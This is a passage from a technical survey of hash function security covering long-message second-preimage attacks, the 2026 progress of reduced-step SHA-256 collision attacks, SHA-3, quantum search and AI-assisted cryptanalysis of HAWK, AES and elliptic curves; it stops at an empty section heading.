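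Hashing a file of 2^k blocks produces 2^k chaining values, and anyone who has the file can compute them all. A forger who finds a block that leads to any of these values can copy the rest of the original file. With 2^k targets, this takes about 2^(n−k) trials instead of 2^n. Robert Winternitz pointed this out in 1984, according to eHash's *GenericAttacksMerkleDamgaard*. But the forged file usually differs in length from the original, and the last block includes the length, so the digests don't match.

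Kelsey and Schneier overcame this defense by starting the forged file with a section whose length the forger can adjust afterwards. To build it, the forger finds a collision between a piece one block long and a piece two blocks long. From the resulting chaining value, they find another collision between one block and three, then between one block and five, and so on. Using the longer piece adds 1 block in the first pair, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and twice as many in each later pair. The forger writes the number of extra blocks needed in binary, where each 1 marks a pair in which to use the longer piece. Every combination of pieces ends in the same chaining value.

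The forger then looks for a block that links the end of this section to one of the original file's chaining values. When they find one, they set the front section to the length that puts the linking block in the right place and copy the rest of the original. The forged file has the same length and the same digest as the original. The total work is about

k × 2^(n/2+1) + 2^(n−k+1),

where the first term is the cost of the front section and the second is the cost of the linking block.

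A file of 2^40 bytes, or about one terabyte, has 2^34 blocks of 64 bytes, so k = 34. SHA-512 uses blocks twice as long, so k = 33 for the same file.

| Function | Brute force | Front section | Linking block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2^128 | 2^70 | 2^95 |
| SHA-1 | 2^160 | 2^86 | 2^127 |
| SHA-256 | 2^256 | 2^134 | 2^223 |
| SHA-512 | 2^512 | 2^262 | 2^480 |

Finding the linking block takes nearly all the computation. For MD5, the attack takes roughly 350 million times fewer computations than Sasaki and Aoki's. An installation that computes 10^18 digests a second would need about 1,250 years, and one a thousand times faster would need 15 months. MD5 is therefore much weaker against second preimages for a terabyte file than for a short document. SHA-256 also loses 33 bits of strength, but 2^223 computations are still far from feasible. Even for the longest file that SHA-256 accepts, about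 2^55 blocks, the attack would take about 2^202 computations. Because of this attack, NIST rates SHA-256's second-preimage strength lower for very long files.

These figures assume that the attacker has the original file and enough memory to store its chaining values. For MD5 and a terabyte file, those values take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. The attack would still not beat brute force under Wilcox-O'Hearn's rule, because time multiplied by memory is 2^129. Here too, the rule gives memory too much weight. Searching a shared table from many processors would cause delays, but Kelsey and Schneier note that known methods of parallel search keep the effort close to their estimate.

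The forger has limited control over the result. The link can fall anywhere in the file, so on average the front section replaces half of the original, mostly with filler. The forger can keep the first few thousand blocks if the file needs them to open properly. A later variation of the attack replaces only a few blocks but requires somewhat more computation.

A designer can prevent the attack by making the chaining value longer than the digest. SHA-3 does this. The part of its internal state that message blocks cannot directly change is twice as long as the digest, according to *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026). For SHA3-256 that is 512 bits, so linking to one of 2^34 states would take about 2^478 trials, far more than brute force. Kelsey and Schneier also suggested mixing a block counter into every call to the compression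 function. Pieces of different lengths would then leave the counter at different values, so the front section would no longer work.

Splitting a long file into pieces and recording a digest for each does not automatically solve the problem. Merkle had already noted that an attacker with 2^k n-bit digests can match one of them in about 2^(n−k) trials, however good the hash function is. If the file has a million pieces and the attacker is willing to replace any one of them, the search takes about a millionth as many trials as it would for a single digest.

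## SHA-256: how far attacks had reached by 2026

Preimage attacks have made little progress against SHA-256, but collision attacks on it advanced further in 2026 than in the previous twelve years. SHA-256 belongs to the SHA-2 family, which the NSA designed and NIST first published in 2001, four years before the first attack on full SHA-1. SHA-512, the other main member of the family, works the same way but has 80 steps instead of 64 and uses 64-bit words instead of 32-bit ones.

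### What changed from SHA-1

SHA-256 cuts each block into sixteen words, W(0) to W(15), and computes 48 more from them. Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026), in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, give the formula:

W(i) = σ1[W(i−2)] + W(i−7) + σ0[W(i−15)] + W(i−16).

The additions are modulo 2^32. The function σ0 makes three copies of a word, rotates two of them by 7 and 18 places, shifts the third by 3 places so that some bits drop off the end, and XORs the three together. σ1 does the same with 17, 19 and 10 places.

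SHA-1 makes each new message word by simply XORing four earlier words and rotating the result by one place. One flipped bit therefore stays one bit in each new word it enters, and an attacker can calculate all the later differences without knowing the message. In SHA-256, a flipped bit in W(16) changes up to three bits of W(18) and up to five of W(20), before carries spread the change further. The carries also depend on the actual words, so the attacker can't work with differences alone. Attacks on SHA-1 also need rotated copies of a disturbance vector to obey the message expansion formula, and the shift in SHA-256 prevents this because it drops bits at one end.

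SHA-256's steps are also harder to control than SHA-1's. SHA-1 computes one new value per step, and an attacker can cancel a flipped bit with corrections in the next five message words. SHA-256 computes two new values per step from the previous eight, and the corrections can extend over the next eight words.

Nobody has published a sparse pattern of differences that runs through all 64 steps. Attackers instead let a few early message words differ and make the differences cancel, both in the working values and in the formula for later words. The two computations then agree until the formula brings a difference back. *New Collision Attacks on Round-Reduced SHA-512* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the words that differ in each attack. In the 31-step attack, these are words 5 to 9, 16 and 18. W(31) must also differ, because only one term in its formula, σ0[W(16)], differs. The attack therefore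 works only for steps 0 to 30.

*Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer pattern, in which words 4 to 8, 12, 13, 20 and 22 differ. The next word to differ is W(35), so the pattern covers 35 steps. Shifting the pattern one word later covers 36 steps, and further shifts cover up to 39. But the attacker chooses only the first sixteen words, so each shift leaves more of the cancellation to chance.

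This pattern cannot go beyond 39 steps, so attackers will need a new one to reach 40. If the pattern started at word 9, W(16) would have to be the same in both messages, but it would differ because W(9) would be the only differing term in its formula.

### The collision record

In 2008 Indesteege, Mendel and colleagues published colliding messages for 24 steps. The table shows how the record has changed since then. It gives the work required in calls to the compression function, or a close equivalent.

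| Date | Steps, out of 64 | Cost | Collision produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 2^28.5 | Yes |
| 2011 | 27 | practical | Yes |
| 2013 | 28 | practical | Yes |
| 2013 | 31 | 2^65.5 | No |
| 2024 | 31 | 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads | Yes |
| May 2026 | 35 | practical | Yes |
| June 2026 | 36 | 2^58.1 | Yes |
| June 2026 | 37 (first attacked in February) | 2^79.1 | No |
| June 2026 | 38 | 2^104.3 | No |
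| November 2026 | 38 | 2^90.9 | No |
| November 2026 | 39 | 2^98.7 | No |
| | 64 (full function) | 2^128 (brute force) | No |

An installation that computes 10^18 digests a second would need about a week for the 37-step attack, 73 years for the faster of the 38-step attacks and 16,000 years for 39 steps.

In June, Li and colleagues had a path for 39 steps but no useful attack. Their method left 168 conditions to chance, and meeting them all would have taken 2^168 trials, far more than brute force. Five months later, Porechna and colleagues used the same path in an attack with a complexity of 2^98.7.

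Porechna and colleagues' attack uses two blocks, like most recent attacks on SHA-256. Li (2024), in *Practical Collision on SHA-256*, traces this method to Florian Mendel's 2013 work. The first block is random and the same in both messages, and only supplies a chaining value. The second block contains the differences. Earlier attackers had fixed all the early working values in this block, but Porechna and colleagues noticed that four of them could vary. They use two of these to turn the condition on W(16) into a search for two inputs that give a small function the same output, which takes about 2^11 evaluations for each solution instead of 2^32 trials. They use the other two to produce 9.7 million versions of the second block that all keep W(16) correct, and test these against the condition on W(17).

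The rest depends on chance. A trial meets the condition on W(17) with probability 2^-32, and steps 18 to 38 then produce a collision with probability about 2^-74.5, so the attack needs about 2^106.5 trials. About 2^7.8 trials take as much work as one call to the compression function, so the total work is equivalent to about 2^98.7 calls. The attack needs only a megabyte of memory. Nobody has run the whole attack, but Porechna and colleagues measured the probability for the last steps in experiments.

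The attack began as entries on HashSmash, a public website where people submit attacks on shortened hash functions and an automated judge tests the components. Four participants built the first version in October 2026, and later entries improved it until mid-November. Gong, Wei, Zhang and Wei independently attacked 39 steps that month, with a complexity of 2^108.8.

The same pattern of words gives an attack on 39 of SHA-512's 80 steps. Li and colleagues estimated in June that it would take 2^178 operations, and Porechna and colleagues estimated about 2^101 in November. Brute force would take 2^256. The attack leaves 41 steps of SHA-512 unreached, compared with 25 for SHA-256.

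### What automated solvers contributed

Li (2024), in *Collisions on SHA-2*, divides a collision attack into three tasks: choosing which message words will differ, finding a path for the differences through the steps, and then finding two messages that follow the path. Researchers now use SAT solvers for much of this work. These are general-purpose programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Here the values represent the bits of the two hash computations, and the conditions encode the rules of each step.

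In *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) could reach only 28 steps of SHA-256 with an ordinary SAT solver. They reached 38 steps when they added a computer algebra system, but they had to modify SHA-256's starting value to do so.

Attackers first used solvers to search for paths. In 2024, a solver-based tool led to a 39-step collision from a chaining value that the attackers chose, according to an abstract circulated by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024). The previous record for this easier kind of attack was 38 steps, set in 2013. The same line of research produced an ordinary 31-step collision attack that took only 2^49.8 operations but needed 2^48 units of memory. In *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the memory requirement and found a colliding pair in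 1.2 hours.

Researchers were still choosing the differing message words by hand, which was slow and difficult. In *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that nobody could get past 31 steps without new patterns of these words, so they wrote a program to find them. With it, they reached 37 steps in February 2026.

They also gave the solver a more accurate description of the function. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in the models for SHA-512. If a bit x changes from 0 to 1 and x ⊕ y ⊕ z must do the same, then y and z have to be equal, but the older models omitted this condition. With a model that included it, they found a path that reduced the work of attacking 31 steps of SHA-512 from 2^94.7 to 2^85.5, though the attack needed more memory.

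### How worrying is 39 out of 64?

When Li and colleagues announced their 31-step collision, they wrote that it was far from threatening SHA-256, and also that nearly half of the function was now practically broken. We can't tell from the number of steps which of these points matters more. Progress has been very uneven. Attacks gained seven steps between 2008 and 2013, none in the next twelve years, and eight in 2026. Steps also differ greatly in how much work they add, and the attack on 37 steps takes about two million times as much work as the attack on 36.

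There are good reasons for calm about SHA-256. The pattern behind this year's progress has reached its limit, and attacks still fall 25 steps short of the full 64. In 2013, the easier kind of attack, in which the attacker chooses the chaining value, reached seven more steps than ordinary collision attacks. That gap suggested that ordinary attacks had room to improve, but it has since closed, with both records now at 39 steps.

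Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, expects established hash functions to withstand AI as well. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he argues that they have no mathematical structure to exploit. They combine addition with XOR, and each operation disrupts any pattern that is simple in terms of the other. He also considers nearly all attacks on such functions to be forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored so thoroughly that AI is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack.

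His first argument is stronger than his second. Differential cryptanalysis broke MD5 and SHA-1 years after researchers discovered it, so SHA-256 could fall without a new class of attack. The advances of 2026 all used this known class too.

The long standstill is also weaker evidence of SHA-256's strength than it seemed. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to patterns that people had to construct by hand and to imperfect search tools. Once they had better tools, the record rose by six steps in one jump. Between June and November, the computation needed for the 39-step attack then fell by a factor of 2^69, with no change to the path.

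SHA-1's history shows that the number of steps broken in practice can be a poor guide to how close a full attack is. In 2005 researchers could produce collisions for only 58 of its 80 steps, yet Wang's team already had a theoretical attack on all 80, which was possible because sparse disturbance vectors extend across all the steps. The main uncertainty about SHA-256 is whether it has something comparable, and reduced-step attacks have not resolved this.

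On December 3, 2026, NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections about cryptography in view of AI's progress. The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet, without naming the affected algorithms (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). Nothing in these announcements suggested that SHA-256 was affected.

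### SHA-3, an independent design

After Wang's attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, NIST worried that similar attacks might work on SHA-2, which used the same block-by-block chain and similar steps. In 2007 it opened a public competition for a new hash function, which drew 64 entries. By the time NIST chose the winner in 2012, SHA-2 had held up well, so NIST presented the new function as an addition to SHA-2 instead of a replacement. The winner was Keccak, by Joan Daemen and three colleagues. Part of its appeal was that it had little in common with SHA-2. NIST published it as the SHA-3 standard in 2015.

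SHA-3 is a sponge, a design that takes in the file piece by piece and then gives out the digest. SHA3-256 works as follows:

1. Start with a state of 1,600 bits, all zero. The first 1,088 bits are the rate and the other 512 are the capacity.
2. XOR the next 1,088 bits of the padded file into the rate.
3. Scramble the whole state with a fixed, reversible procedure of 24 rounds.
4. Repeat the second and third steps to the end of the file, then output the first 256 bits of the state.

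The attacker can directly change only the rate. If two files lead to the same capacity, the attacker can use the next block to make the rates equal too, which gives a collision. Finding two matching 512-bit capacities by brute force takes about 2^256 trials, while finding two matching digests takes only about 2^128.

SHA-3's rounds use no message expansion and no addition, so there are no carries. The only nonlinear operation replaces each bit a with a ⊕ (¬b ∧ c), where b and c are two neighboring bits, ¬ swaps 0 and 1, and ∧ gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A method for steering differences through SHA-256's expansion formula would therefore not apply to SHA-3.

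Some attacks on SHA-3 also have no obvious counterpart for SHA-256. Yan and colleagues attack five of the 24 rounds of SHA3-384 by following differences within a single state. The state consists of 64-bit strings, and the attack uses states in which the two halves of each string are equal. Every operation in a round preserves this symmetry except the one that adds a few constant bits. An attacker who limits the disruption from these constants can steer many messages towards a small set of digests, where a birthday search finds a collision sooner. In SHA-256, shifts and carries would quickly destroy such a symmetry.

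The two designs could still fail together, because differential cryptanalysis and SAT solvers apply to both. But a forger who has to match both a SHA-256 digest and a SHA-3 digest needs an attack that works on both functions at once. Few people use both digests for protection, and official policy does not always encourage it. *CNSA and SHA3-256 usage within IETF's HPKE* (Andersen, 2025) quotes NSA guidance that does not approve SHA-3 as a general-purpose hash function. For US national security systems, the agency relies on SHA-384 and SHA-512, the longer members of the SHA-2 family.

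### Quantum computers

Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than they threaten today's public-key cryptography. The main attack is an algorithm Lov Grover discovered in 1996, which finds one correct input among N in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs about N. It starts with all N inputs in superposition, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of an input's amplitude is the probability of measuring that input. Each step raises the correct input's amplitude by roughly 2/√N and lowers the others, so after about 0.8 × √N steps a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

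A quantum search for a preimage of a SHA-256 digest would take about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. A quantum computer that evaluated SHA-256 a billion times a second would need about 10^22 years. The speed of the search grows only with the square root of the number of machines, so finishing within a year would take about 10^44 of them. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm that only runs the function and looks at its output can do substantially better. Their proof does not exclude an attack that exploits a weakness inside SHA-256.

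In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp combined Grover's quantum search with a table to find collisions. For an n-bit digest, the attacker computes the digests of 2^(n/3) inputs and stores them. About one in 2^(2n/3) other inputs has a digest in the table, and Grover's algorithm finds such an input in about 2^(n/3) steps. For SHA-256 that is about 2^85 steps, compared with 2^128 for an ordinary birthday search.

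The difficulty is the table, which would have 2^85 entries and occupy more than 10^27 bytes. The quantum computer would also have to look up many entries in superposition, so ordinary disks would not work. In 2009 Daniel J. Bernstein objected that anyone who could build this much hardware would do better to build ordinary processors. Collision searches divide almost perfectly among processors, so 2^85 processors would need only about 2^43 steps each.

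| Collision search for a 256-bit digest | Steps | Processors or memory units | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, one processor | 2^128 | 1 | 2^128 |
| Ordinary search, many processors | 2^43 | 2^85 | 2^128 |
| Brassard, Høyer and Tapp | 2^85 | 2^85 | 2^171 |
| Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher | 2^102 | 2^51 | 2^154 |

Multiplying time by memory was too strict a test for some of the preimage attacks on older functions, because memory is cheaper than processors. The test is a much stronger objection to the method of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp, which would break even only if a unit of memory cost less than a seven-trillionth as much as a processor. Memory that works in superposition is likely to be far more expensive than ordinary memory.

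André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher partly answered the objection in 2017 with an algorithm that needs only a small quantum computer and ordinary storage. It is the more serious threat in principle, since the 2^51 digests it stores would fit in a large data center. But its 2^102 steps would take a single quantum computer about 200 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Anyone who wants a wider margin can use SHA-512, which raises the number of steps to about 2^205.

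## Other primitives, and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

MD5 and SHA-1 were broken by differential attacks that improved over many years. Some other primitives failed because their keys were too short, and others failed without warning. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses that human experts had missed.

### DES, SIKE and AES

A cipher encrypts data with a secret key. The US government adopted the cipher DES in 1977 with a key of only 56 bits, so an attacker who knows part of an encrypted message can try all 2^56 (about 7 × 10^16) keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that year that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

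Cryptanalysts also found attacks on DES that beat brute force, but these attacks mattered little in practice. The best of them, which Mitsuru Matsui carried out in 1994, required about 2^43 blocks of known plaintext encrypted with one key, or some 70 terabytes. DES resisted differential cryptanalysis well because its designers at IBM had known of the method since 1974, though they kept it secret. Its short key was the same kind of fault as MD5's short digest. DES lasted 21 years, and anyone who followed the price of computing could have forecast roughly when it would fail.

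Nobody could have made such a forecast for SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was designed to resist quantum computers. SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Each party's secret is a route through a huge network of these curves. The public key gives the curve at the end of the route and the points on it to which the route maps certain fixed points. The other party needs those mapped points to compute the shared key. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that an attacker can use them to recover the secret route. Using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, they could check guesses for one short stretch of the route at a time instead of having to guess the whole route at once.

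SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when an attack broke it. According to Anthropic, the attack took an hour on a laptop. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists 47 candidates from NIST competitions that have known practical breaks, and NIST had dropped all of them except SIKE by the end of the second round. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011 and lasted eleven years. Until the last month of that period, nobody had published anything close to a practical attack.

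AES, which NIST adopted in 2001 to replace DES, remains secure in practice. Its most common version, AES-128, has a 128-bit key and scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds. Each added round makes an attack much harder. Fluri and colleagues put the work at about 2^16 for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds that takes about 2^126 operations instead of the 2^128 needed to try every key. By the usual convention, AES-128 has therefore been theoretically broken for 15 years, but the attack is still infeasible and has made no difference to users.

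### HAWK

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a seven-round version of AES and on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST had chosen HAWK as one of nine schemes for the third round of its competition to select new signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

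HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers start from a simple lattice, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers, and disguise it. If the columns of a matrix B describe the original grid, the disguised one is

B′ = OBU,

where O rotates the grid and U describes the same points in a different way. The attacker knows B and B′ and has to find O or U.

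Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find certain symmetries of HAWK's lattice could exploit them, but they had not settled whether there was an efficient way to find them. Mythos found a symmetry that nobody had used. With it, an attacker can recover a HAWK-n key by finding the shortest vector in a lattice of only n/2 + 1 dimensions. This still takes exponential time, but the exponent is smaller. The figures for the two larger sizes come from *Beyond LWE* (2026).

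| Version | Estimated cost of finding the key before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a challenge. The attack reduces the work of breaking it by a factor of 67 million, and the Anthropic researchers recovered a key in hours on a single server. Breaking the larger versions is still impractical. Anthropic described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but in the table the exponent for HAWK-512 falls by only 28 percent, to a cautious estimate of 108 bits. Aumasson notes that the paper also gives a speculative estimate of 81 bits, which is closer to Anthropic's description.

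Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. HAWK left the competition on July 29, the day after the announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, and the computing cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas and which software to use to check them.

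### Seven rounds of AES

The AES attack, like the preimage attacks on MD5, is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes a large table of fingerprints in advance, then makes guesses about the key and looks up the results. At one stage, earlier attackers had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures the time.

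Nobody could carry out this attack, because the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At 10^18 messages a second, that would take 1.3 million years.

This result also cost about $100,000, and the human help was even less technical. Mythos did little work at first, writing that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent only three more substantive messages, all urging it to keep trying for a difficult result. Mythos then came up with the new fingerprint.

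Checking the attack took much longer than finding it. Two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it produces a key that anyone can test. An AI model that finds many impractical attacks could leave human experts with a large backlog of results to check.

Mythos made a much larger advance against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took 2^86 operations and 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also recovered keys from a version of the Serpent cipher reduced from 32 rounds to 6. Its gains against SHA-1 were small.

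Fluri and colleagues tested such abilities more widely by giving five AI models 191 tasks based on real ciphers, hash functions and public-key schemes. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes for which practical attacks were already known. They recalled some of these attacks from memory, but in many cases they found a different attack from the published one. They also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme from a NIST competition. The models found widely used ciphers such as AES far harder to break, even with fewer rounds.

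### The disclosures of December 2026

Many people confused two announcements about cryptography that came within a week of each other. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for exchanging keys and signing. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, estimates that an attack on even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The algorithm gains its advantage as the components of a lattice grow, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each component at size 256 and add more components when they need more strength.

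Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers but was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

The second announcement concerned cryptography in use today. On December 2, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

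On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

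The press soon reported that the weak point was elliptic curves, which protect most secure web connections. In ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point to itself d times. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve is a kind of birthday search for two different sums that give the same point. For an N-bit curve this takes about 2^(N/2) steps, or 2^128 for the common 256-bit curves.

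Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had already concluded on December 2 that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. His evidence was that the NSA had told operators to look for curves other than the longer P-384 and P-521, and had accepted P-384 and RSA, another system, as temporary substitutes. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

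Unnamed sources told the New York Times that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic curves since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced it in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). The sources said the weakness affected only a weaker version of the technology.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several further, less certain details. A source told Bruce Schneier that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, at least in the cryptographers' sense. Marin Ivezic's sources expected the lab to need six months or more to demonstrate the attack. John D. Cook passed on speculation that the strength of an N-bit curve had dropped from N/2 bits to N/3.

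If that speculation is right, a 256-bit curve now offers about 85 bits of strength. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about a year and a half to find a key, instead of trillions of years. P-384 would keep 128 bits, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it. The speculation fits the known facts, but it is based on a rumor, and by December 8 neither company had confirmed that elliptic curves were involved.

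Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the 1980s and came into wide use in the early 2000s. If the reports are accurate, its most common curves were in service for about 25 years before anyone is known to have found a serious weakness. Like SIKE, they would have failed because of a mathematical discovery that nobody could have predicted from the earlier attacks.

### What this implies for hash functions

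Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention hash functions, but their statement suggests that the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families are unaffected. One of the post-quantum standards they described as unaffected is SLH-DSA, NIST's Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard, whose security depends only on the difficulty of attacking a hash function from either family.

In the simplest signature of this kind, which signs one bit, the signer chooses two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the digest of each. To sign, they reveal the secret for the chosen bit, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published digest. To change the bit, a forger needs a preimage of the other digest, meaning a string that hashes to it. SLH-DSA combines many such secrets so that the same key can sign many long messages.

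A practical preimage attack on SHA-256 or SHA-3 would therefore have threatened SLH-DSA. The two companies described the standard as unaffected, which suggests that they had found no such attack.

The inference is weaker for collisions. In the basic form of SLH-DSA, the signer mixes an unpredictable value into each message before hashing it. This stops an attacker from preparing a collision, as a random serial number does in a certificate. SLH-DSA could therefore survive a collision attack on SHA-256 that would be disastrous for other uses of the hash. ML-DSA in its basic form lacks this protection and uses a hash function from the SHA-3 family, so the statement is better evidence about collisions in SHA-3 than in SHA-2.

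It is also unclear how hard the companies looked. In their assessment of the lattice papers, the CIRG cryptographers urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a hash function survived a long search or a brief one.

### Will language models break symmetric cryptography?

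Cryptographers class hash functions and ciphers like AES as symmetric cryptography, unlike public-key schemes such as HAWK and elliptic curves. Three days after the July announcement, Aumasson predicted that language models would not break any established scheme. He cited these functions' lack of mathematical structure, their overall construction, which often has a security proof, and thousands of hours of unpublished failed attacks. He added that researchers often find the biases they exploit by experiment, without understanding why they exist, which makes the work harder for a model than pure reasoning. He considered Mythos's failure to find anything better the most telling result on AES.

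Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same results. Its researchers wrote that in one year language models had gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years, and that people should not assume the models would "plateau at this level". They expected important weaknesses to turn up mainly in ciphers that had received too little study.

These two positions are partly compatible, since Aumasson was defending the most thoroughly studied designs. The events of December also support his view if the weakness is in elliptic curves, which have the kind of mathematical structure he says hash functions lack.

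The attack on LEA fits Aumasson's argument less well. LEA combines additions with XORs, as BLAKE3 does, yet Mythos made an attack on 13 of its rounds practical. Mythos improved attacks on the hash function Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, even though Aumasson names Poseidon as an exception because it has mathematical structure. How much study a function has received may matter as much as its structure. That is reassuring about the heavily studied SHA-256, although attacks on shortened versions of it also improved quickly in 2026.

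No AI model is known to have broken a full-strength symmetric primitive in wide use, and Aumasson's prediction is reasonable for the models he was discussing. It is much less reliable as a forecast for decades or centuries, because one generation of models failing to find an attack is little evidence that later ones will fail too. The lack of published attacks is also becoming weaker evidence that none have been found. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their December findings, and according to Schneier, OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. Tangermann cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering broad limits on such research. If an AI company does find a serious attack on a hash function, its users may not learn of it for some time.

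## How long hash functions have lasted, and what that predicts

Forecasts of how long a hash function will stay secure have to start from the public record, even if it omits secret attacks. Valerie Aurora, a programmer who specialized in file systems, turned that record into a chart for LinuxWorld's *The code monkey's guide to cryptographic hashes for content-based addressing* (2007). The chart has a row for each well-known hash function and a column for each year, with colors showing whether the function was unbroken, weakened or broken.

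When Aurora revised her guide in 2009, SHA-1 had already been weakened, and she wrote that most experts expected it to lose its collision resistance within a few years. The first collision came in 2017. Later versions of the chart also count the SHA-2 family as weakened from about 2008, because of attacks on shortened versions of its functions. But no published attack on full SHA-256 beats brute force, so it is still unbroken by the usual convention. The table below covers the record through December 2026. Most of its publication dates come from Wilcox-O'Hearn's survey for Electric Coin Co., though some sources date RIPEMD to 1992.

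| Function | Published | First serious warning | First theoretical break | First practical collision | End of official approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 1990 | 1991 | 1995 | 1995 | Never a US standard |
| RIPEMD | 1990 | 1997 | 2004 | 2004 | Never a US standard |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | 2004 | Never a US standard |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | 1995 | 1998 | 2004 | 1995 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2005 | 2017 | 2013 for new signatures, 2030 for everything else |
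| RIPEMD-160 | 1996 | Shortened versions only | None | None | Still an international standard |
| SHA-256 | 2001 | Shortened versions only | None | None | Still approved |
| SHA-3 | 2008 | Shortened versions only | None | None | Still approved |

The first serious warning for MD4 and RIPEMD was an attack on two of their three rounds. For MD5 it was a collision in the compression function, and for SHA-0 it was the NSA's decision to replace the function without saying why. For SHA-1 it was already a theoretical break.

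The three surviving functions differ in security. *Improved Collision Attack on RIPEMD-160* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions for 42 of the function's 80 steps. RIPEMD-160's greater weakness is its digest, which is as short as SHA-1's. Attacks on SHA-256 have reached 39 of 64 steps, but Porechna and colleagues still consider the full function's security margin substantial. SHA-3 has the widest margin. According to its designers, the Keccak Team, the best collision attack reaches only 6 of its 24 rounds.

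### From warning to withdrawal

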